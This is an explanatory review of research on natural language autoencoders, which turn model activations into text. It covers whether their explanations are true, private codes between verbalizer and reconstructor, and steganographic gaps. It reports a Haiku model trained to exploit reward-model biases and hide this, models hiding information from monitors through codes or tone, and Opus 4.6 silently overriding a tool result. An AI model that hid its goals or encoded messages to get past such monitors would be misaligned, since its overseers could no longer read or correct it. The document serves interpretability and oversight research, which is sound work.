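Adding "mouse" to an explanation might make the word more likely regardless of what the model was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. But the result is fragile and does not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

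Vitenko independently tested edited explanations on Qwen3-1.7B as it worked through maths problems. One edit made the explanation predict that Qwen was about to doubt its work, and the other that it would carry on. The table shows how often Qwen's next paragraph opened with doubt.

| Change to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
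| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

These experiments are good evidence that the reconstructor has learned which activations go with which words, but weaker evidence that the original explanations were true. A reconstructor that maps "mouse" to the right activation could push the model towards mice even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the rabbit. Vitenko notes that nobody had checked whether hand-written text would have worked as well in the maths experiment. Šekrst and Geld make the related point that the activation added in the reward experiment may act like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised.

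### Evidence from training data and other methods

The language-switching case doesn't have this weakness, because the confirmation came from training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, a user mentioned drinking vodka and the model replied in Russian. NLA explanations already referred to Russian before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

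This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. It seems unlikely that a false explanation would have led them there by luck. This single case study shows that NLAs can produce a useful hypothesis, but not how often they do.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" had more influence on the answer than one for "ends in 92".

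Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Anthropic reports that for 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, NLA explanations suggested Claude suspected it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA could be responding to anything that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, such as artificial formatting, rather than to a belief about being tested.

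### The auditing task

The most practical test was whether NLAs help an investigator find a hidden motive. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned Haiku and tried to work out why it behaved oddly.

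When agents had no access to Haiku's training data, those with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while those without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers extended an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may have helped the NLA agents somewhat. When agents could search the documents that described the fictional study, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA gave no benefit.

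The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. Like the verbalizers in Li and colleagues' experiments with made-up biographies, it may have reported information from its own weights rather than from the target's activations. This might not matter to an auditor, since the information came from the suspect model either way, but the possibility weakens the evidence that the NLA was reading activations.

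Some evidence suggests that the explanations did not come from recall alone. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, the idea that connected them. The choice of layer should have mattered much less if the verbalizer had relied only on recall.

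## False explanations that still pass the reconstruction test

In its public introduction to NLAs, Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Zhang and Turner tested how well a false explanation can meet this standard. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. They gave one the usual warm start on Claude's summaries. For the other, they told Claude to find the important features of each text and then write something related but entirely false.

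One of the texts advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century, and that the advertisement listed silk, glue, scissors and plastic as required materials. The NLA that learned to write like this is no use to a reader, but after full training it rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA.

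| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

For the last two rows, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of up to 1,000 new texts into separate claims and compared each claim with its text. Zhang and Turner call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true", because nobody knows what the activation contained.

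The two NLAs differ by 0.02 in FVE, but by a factor of about ten in how many of their claims are plausible. A reader could not tell from the reconstruction scores alone which one had learned from false summaries.

The ordinary NLA also did badly. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while its reconstructions improved. Part of the decline may come from explanations becoming more specific, since "equipment for elderly disabled users" is easier to get wrong than "a text about exercise". Lek and colleagues used their own procedure to check the NLA that Anthropic had released for the same model, and found that 92.6% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text, so the problem isn't limited to one training run or one judge.

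### What training removes and what it keeps

Reconstruction training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of each of Claude's summaries. They chose Carthage because Qwen is very unlikely to encode strong feelings about it. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, then stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reconstruction training.

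They also asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to separate from the rest. One summary compared the progress of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 1,000 explanations contained two mentions, neither affectionate, and one of those referred to Carthage College.

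The likely reason is that these explanations can't exceed 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false claim can survive if it varies with the activation. For example, if Claude always described Latin American crafts as Portuguese, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Portuguese" as a reliable sign of a Latin American craft.

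Zhang and Turner suggest this as one way for false explanations to score well. They also suggest that a few true details account for most of the score. Even when Claude was making everything else up, it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. In the arpillera example, it correctly gave the last word as "wheat" before inventing a digression on Japanese pottery.

Good evidence supports the second suggestion. The web post *some observations about nla explanations* examines 40,000 explanations from the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Nearly all of those its author read had three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the surrounding text, and an account of the final token. Deleting the first two parts made the reconstruction only slightly worse, but deleting the third made it much worse. The format probably comes from the warm start, because its prompt tells Claude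 to finish with the very end of the text.

Zhang and Turner then trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps, compared with 0.70 for the full summaries. A good score may mostly mean that the explanation identifies the last word and its immediate surroundings, which leaves the broader claims almost untested.

The final token isn't always this informative. The same post reports that activations on whole words are easy to reconstruct, while those on spaces and punctuation are hard. If the token is "rhythmic", the model is probably processing something about rhythm, but if the token is a space, the model could be processing almost anything.

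### Finding the right activation but not the right claim

Someone using an NLA to oversee a model already knows which activation they are looking at and wants to know whether a particular claim about it is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (October 2026) separately measured whether explanations identify the activation and whether their claims about it are true, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and real user-chatbot conversations.

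Human readers couldn't have made enough judgements, so the NLA's own reconstructor replaced them. It turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one was selected. This favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer, and because the selection depends on a comparison with the real activation, which human readers can't make.

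The first test compared each activation's explanation with eight explanations of activations from other conversations. Across 40 conversations, the activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons.

In the second test, the rivals were copies of the right explanation in which another model had changed one claim to something absent from the conversation. Denamganaï used only the 48% of copies whose meaning had changed, according to a language model judge. The original now won 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, the true figure could plausibly be between 47% and 73%. Rivals with two or four false claims were about as hard to reject as those with one.

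The test may still weakly favor the truth. When Denamganaï swapped a word mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false, the original won between 48% and 51% of the time under six methods. The original won slightly more often against versions with false claims, although the margins of error overlap.

The differences are so small because each edit changes little of the explanation. In one conversation, the original explanation contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival explanation changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The table gives the average reconstruction error across conversations for edits like this one, measured as the angle between the reconstructed and real activations.

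| Measurement | Angle in degrees |
|---|---|
| Error of the original reconstruction | 22 |
| Distance the reconstruction moves after a one-token edit | 1.6 |
| Error added by one false claim | 0.06 |
| Error added by a light rewording that keeps every claim | 1.78 |
| Error added by using another conversation's explanation | 23.86 |

The reconstruction moves by 1.6 degrees but ends up only 0.06 degrees further from the target, because it moves almost exactly sideways. Similarly, a walker 22 miles from a town who walks 1.6 miles at right angles to the road ends up √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06, miles from the town. A true explanation in slightly different words increases the reconstruction error about 30 times as much as a false one in the same words.

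Private wording is unlikely to be the main cause, since the reconstructor usually worked well when an outside model reworded the explanations. A more serious problem is that the test treats the verbalizer's original explanation as true. Given how many false claims NLAs for this model make, some of the originals must have been wrong before anyone edited them. If the user was asking about patents, both "trademark" and "copyright" are false, and the reconstructor has no correct choice. This would pull the result towards 50%.

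Denamganaï also points out that every claim in the test was about the conversation, so a reader with the transcript could have checked it without an NLA. All the false claims were edits, not the verbalizer's own errors. The test gives evidence about how the reconstructor responds to a changed claim, but it can't measure the error rate of ordinary explanations.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto's audit (July 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims that the verbalizer itself had made, taken from a released NLA's explanations of web text. A language model replaced each claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. A claim counts as grounded if this makes the reconstruction noticeably worse.

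The audit doesn't use FVE. Its score is

score = (c − floor) / (1 − floor),

where c is the cosine of the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation, after centring, and the floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs. Zero is what a mismatched explanation would get and 1 is perfect. The explanations scored 0.84. The share of grounded claims depends on how large a drop in the score counts.

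| Drop in score needed to count | Grounded claims |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

A claim is grounded if the reconstructor relies on it, whether or not it is true, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how many claims were false. In Dingeto's synthetic experiments, the reconstructor regularly relied on false wording.

The 2% figure is also a lower bound. To check the method, Dingeto looked for a topic known to be in the activation, and the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, their real share would be around 7 or 8%. This correction is very rough, because a topic is different from a specific claim, but it suggests that the test's insensitivity doesn't fully explain the low result.

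The result also depends heavily on careful editing. Dingeto first tried a commercial model as the editor, and only 68.4% of its edits changed the target claim and nothing else. Most of the rest also rewrote surrounding text, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times higher. The final audit used an open model whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time. Other studies that use language models to edit or judge explanations could have similar undetected problems.

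Masking all the content words in an explanation, such as nouns and verbs, reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.04, while masking only words like "the" and "of" reduced it to 0.72. Changing any one content word usually has little effect, so the high score evidently depends on the gist of the text that these words convey together.

The activation may not have contained the specifics. Probes trained on single activations recovered specific facts about the text only 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for its gist. A verbalizer that has to name a person or a date from an activation that doesn't contain one can only guess. This could explain the false claims, but they are still just as misleading to readers.

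### True and false claims in Claude's explanations

Zhang and Turner, Denamganaï, and Dingeto all used NLAs for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so their experiments are not three independent samples of how NLAs behave. Larger models seem to do better. Zhang and Turner cite Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, where the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. The Opus NLA was much more accurate than Zhang and Turner's own NLA, even though its reconstruction score was lower, with an FVE of 0.61.

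Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether they could use the reconstructor to catch false claims. They deleted claims from Opus 4.6 explanations one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results varied so much that they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

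This is somewhat more encouraging than the Qwen audit, though the two tests measure different things. Deleting a claim removes everything it conveys, including its topic, while changing "trademark" to "copyright" keeps the topic of intellectual property. A reconstructor can depend on a claim's topic without depending on whether the claim is right.

In two studies, further training did not make explanations more truthful, as it should if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose in all three of the open models they trained. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted.

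One of the texts in that study begins "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's explanation correctly conveys that the text gives someone's real name, but it gets the name wrong, listing "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

All these error rates come from comparing explanations with the input text, but an activation isn't a copy of the text. One explanation wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a famous set of royal annals. This counts as an error, but a model reading about Korean records could well have represented those annals internally, which would make the explanation partly right about the model. An explanation can also match the text but misdescribe the activation, which may not hold every detail in the text.

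### Rewarding true claims

The obvious remedy is to reward the verbalizer for making accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained finished NLAs for 50 more steps, using a language model judge to reward claims that the text supported and penalise claims that the text contradicted. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The NLAs became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but otherwise performed about as well as before.

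They first used the judge throughout training, and the explanations became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can avoid penalties by claiming very little, so they recommend using the judge only briefly at the end. The judge can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's plans or beliefs. Training with the judge may make claims about plans and beliefs more accurate too, or it may only make them more convincing by surrounding them with correct details.

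Dingeto tried rewarding grounding instead of truth. The reward went up, but the share of grounded claims barely changed. When the audit was repeated with a threshold of 0.05, the share was 2.5% with one training method and 2.0% with the other, compared with 2.1% before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed what the reward counted. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations only lowered the rate of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%.

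Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task itself. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows it down to east or west. The reconstructor has to give a single answer, and its best guess is no closer on average than it would be without the explanation. The explanation therefore gets no credit for ruling out half the possibilities.

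Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the explanation "east or west" becomes very useful. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. It still doesn't reward truth directly, and the researchers accept that it may reward unsupported wording.

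### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem would remain even if every claim about the text were correct. They separate the part of an explanation that identifies an activation from the part that describes what the activation does, and the reconstruction score can support only the identifying part.

Their main example is a question that Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 in earlier work, about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's internal features suggested that it went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed this way.

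Suppose that one NLA explanation describes the Texas activation as "the state where Dallas is" and another as "the Lone Star State". Both pick out Texas, so an idealised reconstructor that recovers only Texas would score them equally. But only the first gives any idea of how the model reached Austin. A real activation holds more than Texas, and Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the two phrases wouldn't reconstruct it identically. Any difference in score would still depend on how closely each reconstruction matched the activation, not on how much each phrase explained.

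They read Anthropic's deletion test the same way. If the reconstructor were detecting truth, it shouldn't matter whether a false claim was related to the text. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if only closeness to the activation counts. True claims about the text would then do best because they tend to be the closest. The deleted claims were all about the input, so the test didn't cover claims about what the model was doing.

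One reply is that the wording about a state's role can affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, the resulting activation altered the model's choice of numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. Their argument seems right about what the score can prove. It doesn't show that NLA explanations usually get a state's role wrong, and describing the role might often be an efficient way for a verbalizer to identify the state.

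### Reading for themes and checking elsewhere

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic don't treat the score as proof either. They advise reading explanations for their themes rather than for individual claims, and giving more weight to a claim that appears at several positions in the text. Claims about the input can be checked against it. They treat other claims as hypotheses to test by other methods, such as changing the prompt or searching the training data.

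They have some evidence for the advice about repetition. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the earlier explanations. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the same verbalizer writes all ten explanations, so repetition isn't independent confirmation. If it tends to guess a favourite food from a person's name, as the verbalizers in Li and colleagues' experiments apparently did, it may make the same wrong guess ten times.

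Where a claim appears can matter as well as how often it appears. In the rigged calculator case, the explanations mentioned deception only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave an answer that differed from the tool's. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had been planning to deceive anyone. An auditor who read only that explanation could easily have concluded that the model was planning deception.

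Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers could confirm the suspicion about language switching by finding the faulty training examples, but nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested or has a hidden goal. Researchers can plant a goal in a model and see whether an NLA reveals it, but a model in ordinary use doesn't come with a record of its goals.

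They propose printing the identifying and characterising parts of an explanation in separate fields, and marking the characterising part as a hypothesis until it has passed a test. They also want the error rate for checkable claims published next to the FVE, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that can't be checked. This caution is sensible, but it assumes that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often as checkable ones. Nobody has measured how often NLAs are wrong about a model's reasoning, and the rate could be lower than it is for names and dates.

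One suggested test of an important claim is to edit it and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two activations are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the claim. If they differ, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between them and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

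## Private codes exposed by an independent decoder

Most of the false claims in released NLA explanations barely affect the reconstruction, so the score gives an auditor no reason to believe them. A private code is more misleading because its wording is false, but changing that wording makes the reconstruction worse, so the score appears to support it. Dingeto found private codes in all five of the small NLAs trained by the standard method on made-up stories, and then showed that a reconstructor from outside the pair could make little use of them.

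### How partners drift into conventions

The philosopher David Lewis analysed the basic situation as a signalling game. One player sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The other sees only the signal and acts on it, and both win if the action fits the state. In Lewis's example, a sexton hangs one lantern in a church tower if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Paul Revere passes on the warning. Two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked equally well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises Lewis as saying that a signal's meaning is just the convention the pair settles into.

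With more states, there are more conventions the players could settle on. Suppose the players need a word for each of four topics and can choose from "tax", "football", "cookery" and "astronomy". There are 24 ways to match the words to the topics, and any of them gives a perfect score once both players have learned it. Only one of the 24 agrees with English, and nine use the wrong word for every topic.

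In an NLA, the activations are the states of this game and the explanations are the signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a warm start, which puts the pair close to the English convention. The penalty for drifting helps keep the pair there, but the reward for reconstruction doesn't.

One possible remedy is to have the verbalizer write for several reconstructors. If it uses "umbrella" to mean rabbits, this works only with reconstructors that have learned the code. But if all of them train on the verbalizer's text, they can all learn it, so adding reconstructors should help only if some of them continue to interpret "umbrella" in its ordinary sense.

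Denamganaï mentions a related method called off-belief learning, which trains agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. In a card game, partners who have practised together might use "this card is red" to mean "play this card next". Off-belief learning is meant to produce signals whose meaning comes only from the game. NLA training includes no such measure, even though the verbalizer trains with one reader and then writes for another, the human.

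Changing the task can also change the language. In games devised by Mu and Goodman, which Denamganaï also describes, the speaker conveys a whole set, such as everything that is red or blue. In one version, the listener must apply the message to members of the set that the speaker never saw. The resulting languages were more systematic than those from games about single objects. That should make them easier to learn, but an independent decoder would still have to learn them before it could read the messages.

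### Stories with known answers

Dingeto generated the texts from a template so as to know exactly which claims were true. A program picks each story's name, place, object, activity and ending at random from short lists. The target was a small language model trained on 120,000 of these stories.

The researcher recorded the target's activation partway through each story, after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The activation can't contain information about those last two details, because the target hasn't read them yet and can't predict them.

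In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer wrote that Mia is at the market with a mirror, and later paints and finds a shell. This explanation scored 0.94 out of 1 for reconstruction. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, as in the audit of web text, and used 0.05 as the threshold for grounding.

| Claim | Correct value | Drop in score when changed | Result |
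|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
| market | forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| shell | bead | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The reconstructor relied most on "paint", which describes an event that the target hadn't reached, so the word must have conveyed something else. It might have helped to identify Mia, which would explain why changing her name made so little difference, but the experiment doesn't establish what any of these words had come to mean.

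The standard training method produced codes in all three runs with these stories and in both runs with a second template about customers in a marketplace. To detect them, Dingeto compared the percentage of claims of one type that were grounded with the percentage that were true. If 80% of the claims about places are grounded and only 20% are true, at least 60% must be both grounded and false. For coded claims, the difference between the two rates ranged from 30 to 80 percentage points.

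In the marketplace stories, probes recovered some details from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but those details appeared correctly in the verbalizer's output only 15% to 26% of the time. Missing information alone therefore doesn't explain the codes.

This setting probably makes codes more likely than usual. The warm start trained the verbalizer to describe the whole story, so it had to name an activity and an ending that the activation couldn't contain. Those words had no true content to convey, so the pair could use them for something else. An NLA that could leave out details missing from the activation would have fewer spare words.

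### Swapping the decoder

A false claim can help a reconstructor without being part of a private code. If a story is set in a forest and the explanation says "wood", any competent reader will benefit somewhat from the mistake. To test whether the useful false wording was a convention between the verbalizer and its reconstructor, Dingeto kept the explanations and replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output.

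In the coded positions, 53% to 89% of claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with 8% to 23% with the independent one. True claims that had been grounded with the original generally stayed grounded.

A reader who takes the words literally should behave this way. Replacing a correct name with an incorrect one does harm, but if "market" means market, it is already the wrong place for Mia's story, so replacing it with another wrong place does no harm on average.

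The overall reconstruction score also fell. Dingeto calls the difference the evaluator gap:

evaluator gap = score with the original reconstructor − score with the independent reconstructor.

The gap between an explanation's score with its partner decoder and its score with an independent decoder ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in the standard runs. An explanation that scored 0.80 with its partner would therefore score between 0.42 and 0.63 with an independent decoder.

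A gap in the overall score could also mean that the independent reconstructor was worse at its job. The results for individual claims help to rule this out, as these invented figures for the share of grounded claims illustrate:

| Reconstructor | True claims | Coded claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original partner | 80% | 80% |
| Weaker reader that knows the code | 50% | 50% |
| Capable reader that doesn't know the code | 80% | 15% |

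In the experiment, the independent decoder lost only the coded part of the explanations, as expected if it lacked the code. A weaker reader would have recovered less from every part.

A weaker reader might still produce this result, because most of the true claims were about details that the activation represented strongly, and a poor reconstructor might handle those while failing on the rest. Results from target models trained with Dingeto's proposed remedy make this less likely. With those models, independent reconstructors relied on all the true claims about the name, place and object, and the evaluator gap was only about 0.003. However, those were different target models, and their activations may have been easier to reconstruct.

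The result doesn't seem to depend on the template's wording either. Dingeto trained another independent reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence structures and a different order of details, so they shared only the key words with the original explanations. The figures changed by no more than about 0.05.

### Looking for codes in released NLAs

The evidence from full-sized NLAs is more reassuring, though less direct. Rewording the explanations usually lowers their score only slightly, and DeepSeek could use them even though it had not been trained with either half of an NLA.

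The web post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* changes the writer instead of the reader. It fits a mathematical map from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to those of Gemma 3 27B, and uses that map to translate 45 of Qwen's features. Gemma's verbalizer, which was never trained on Qwen, then describes the translated features. Its descriptions are much closer in meaning to those from Qwen's own verbalizer than descriptions of random directions are.

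The two verbalizers trained with different partners, so they are unlikely to have invented the same code. But they could agree about the topic of a feature and still use some details as a private code. The comparison measures only overall similarity in meaning, so it would probably miss a code like "mirror" for "compass" if the rest of the description matched.

Reconstructors can also adapt to a style of text that contains no code. When Dingeto gave the released Qwen reconstructor the original text instead of the explanation, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Dingeto takes this mainly as evidence that the explanation contains much more than a restatement of the input, and attributes a smaller part of the drop to the reconstructor being used to explanations. That part could be larger than Dingeto suggests, because Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor did fairly well with short stretches of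 original text after training on them. An outside reader therefore needs enough opportunity to learn the format before a low score can be attributed to a code.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto tried several ways to prevent codes, including training the target model so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. This backfired because a reconstruction always leaves out some information, and the training removed that information from the activation too. The target predicted text as well as before, but newly fitted probes could no longer find the details of the story.

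The method that worked is called RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. The researcher chooses some content that should stay readable, such as the name, place and object. During training, simple linear classifiers called heads try to read that content directly from the target's activations, and the target learns to make this easy. The training minimises

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × head loss,

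where w sets how much readability counts. The correct answers for the heads come from the text itself, and no explanation passes between the target and the heads, so they have no wording in which to develop a code.

In principle, an NLA trained on this target could still develop a private code later, but none of the five did. Their claims about the name, place and object were almost always true and grounded, probably because accurate wording had become the easiest way to get a good reconstruction.

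The NLAs still made up activities and endings, and in one test 706 of 800 claims about these were false, but the reconstructor no longer used them. Dingeto had also expected codes to move into other parts of the explanation when RECAP covered only some of the details. This didn't happen in any of three small tests, and the reason is unknown.

RECAP raised the language-modelling loss on the stories by only 0.001 nats, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 0.1% on average.

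### Partial success on a real model

Dingeto then applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small open language model, during further training on ordinary text. The heads had to detect which of 64 common words had appeared recently. Dingeto checked the result by fitting new probes, because the heads had trained alongside the model and might have adapted to it.

This precaution mattered in a version with 512 words, where the heads achieved a low loss but new probes could read nothing extra. Most of the words were absent from any given passage, so the heads had learned to predict "absent" almost every time. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this.

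| Version of Pythia-160M | How well new probes rank present words above absent ones (0.5 is chance) | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| No RECAP | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| RECAP, 64 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| RECAP, 512 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An increase of 0.010 nats in loss lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1%, and the measured increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping a short vocabulary of 512 words readable lowered that probability by 13% to 18%, which is a large reduction.

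The benefit carried over only partly to the explanations, which became much more truthful but still contained a good deal of false wording that the reconstructor relied on. The words named by a new NLA for the RECAP model had really appeared 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. The excess of grounded claims over true ones shrank from 42 to 33 percentage points at the lowest of three grounding thresholds, but only from about 23 to 21 at the threshold used for the stories. These figures come from the NLA's own reconstructor, so they don't show how much of the false wording was private.

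Dingeto tried larger readers and direct rewards for truth, among other changes, but none of them made the explanations as accurate as the probes. When tuned to find as many of the words as the verbalizer did, a probe was right about 80% of the time. Using the probe to check the explanation therefore makes more sense than trusting the explanation alone.

This check also held up against deliberate manipulation of the text. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false one kept the reconstruction score highest. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the adversary's choice lowered it by only 0.022. Probes on the RECAP model still distinguished true words from false ones very well (0.95 on the same scale as in the table), while probes on the ordinary model did no better than chance. RECAP gave no advantage for words it hadn't covered.

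Readability also has to be maintained. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the heads, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved most of the improvement.

The main limitation for auditing is that someone has to decide in advance what should stay readable. That is easy for a list of common words, but much harder for a plan or motive that nobody has thought of. RECAP also guarantees only that the information is in the activation. In Dingeto's tests, changing the activation hardly altered what the model did, so the readable copy may not be the one the model uses.

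### The steganographic gap

The same comparison between an insider and an outsider works for texts other than NLA explanations. The steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues, a receiver's improvement from reading a text minus a sentinel's, applies to any task with known answers. They also define a normalised version:

normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's improvement / receiver's improvement).

In self-decoding, the receiver is the model that wrote the text. If the text raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, the normalised gap is 0.8, meaning the sentinel's gain was four fifths smaller than the receiver's.

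Anwar and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model reasons through a series of coin flips and then says whether the coin ends on heads or tails. They trained one model to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A second model used two code words for each side, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A third used no code.

| Receiver's code words | Sentinel's code words | Normalised gap |
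|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |

In the last two rows, the sentinel is missing two code words, but the gaps are very different. A sentinel that decodes "Sun" and "Moon" can presumably interpret parts of the reasoning and may be able to infer the rest. Counting unfamiliar words is a poor guide to how much the sentinel can do with the text, which is what matters.

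Sentinels can also break a simple code by reasoning for longer. When the researchers had ordinary Qwen models do this with the "Sun" and "Moon" texts, the models worked out the code more often and the gap shrank. A large gap may therefore overstate how private the code is if the sentinel reasoned only briefly.

The gap also depends on the question. In another test, the researchers used a cipher that replaces letters but leaves digits unchanged. The sentinel could still use the numbers to solve maths problems, so the gap for that task was close to zero. When it had to detect whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, the gap grew sharply as the researchers enciphered more words. An auditor who tests only whether a decoder gets the right answer could miss a hidden message about something else.

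### What the gap can miss

A weak sentinel can make open text look coded, but it can also hide a real code, because reading the text may raise its accuracy more than the receiver's. Suppose a text raises a strong receiver's accuracy from 80% to 90% and a weak sentinel's from 30% to 70%. The gap is 10 − 40 = −30 points, which could easily hide a small private code. Anwar and colleagues saw negative gaps of this kind when they used a 3-billion-parameter sentinel with a 14-billion-parameter receiver.

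They recommend comparing several sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. Dingeto's story experiment also used the true claims in the same explanations to check whether the outside reader was competent. This check requires knowing which claims are true, which is rarely possible with real activations.

A zero gap doesn't mean that a text is straightforward. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then use the summaries to decide on them. In the biased data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh ones.

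The trained model and an untrained copy both predicted the decision from the summary about 88% of the time. The untrained copy gained more from reading it, so the gap was negative. The tone conveyed the decision openly, so this wasn't steganography by their definition. But a person reading a gloomy summary might not realise that the applicant's nationality was the reason for its tone.

Further training might have made the encoding private. According to Anwar and colleagues, an earlier study of the same task by Farquhar and colleagues found that a model first used tone in this public way, then switched to a private scheme after many more training steps. A swap test done early in training could therefore find no private code even if one develops later.

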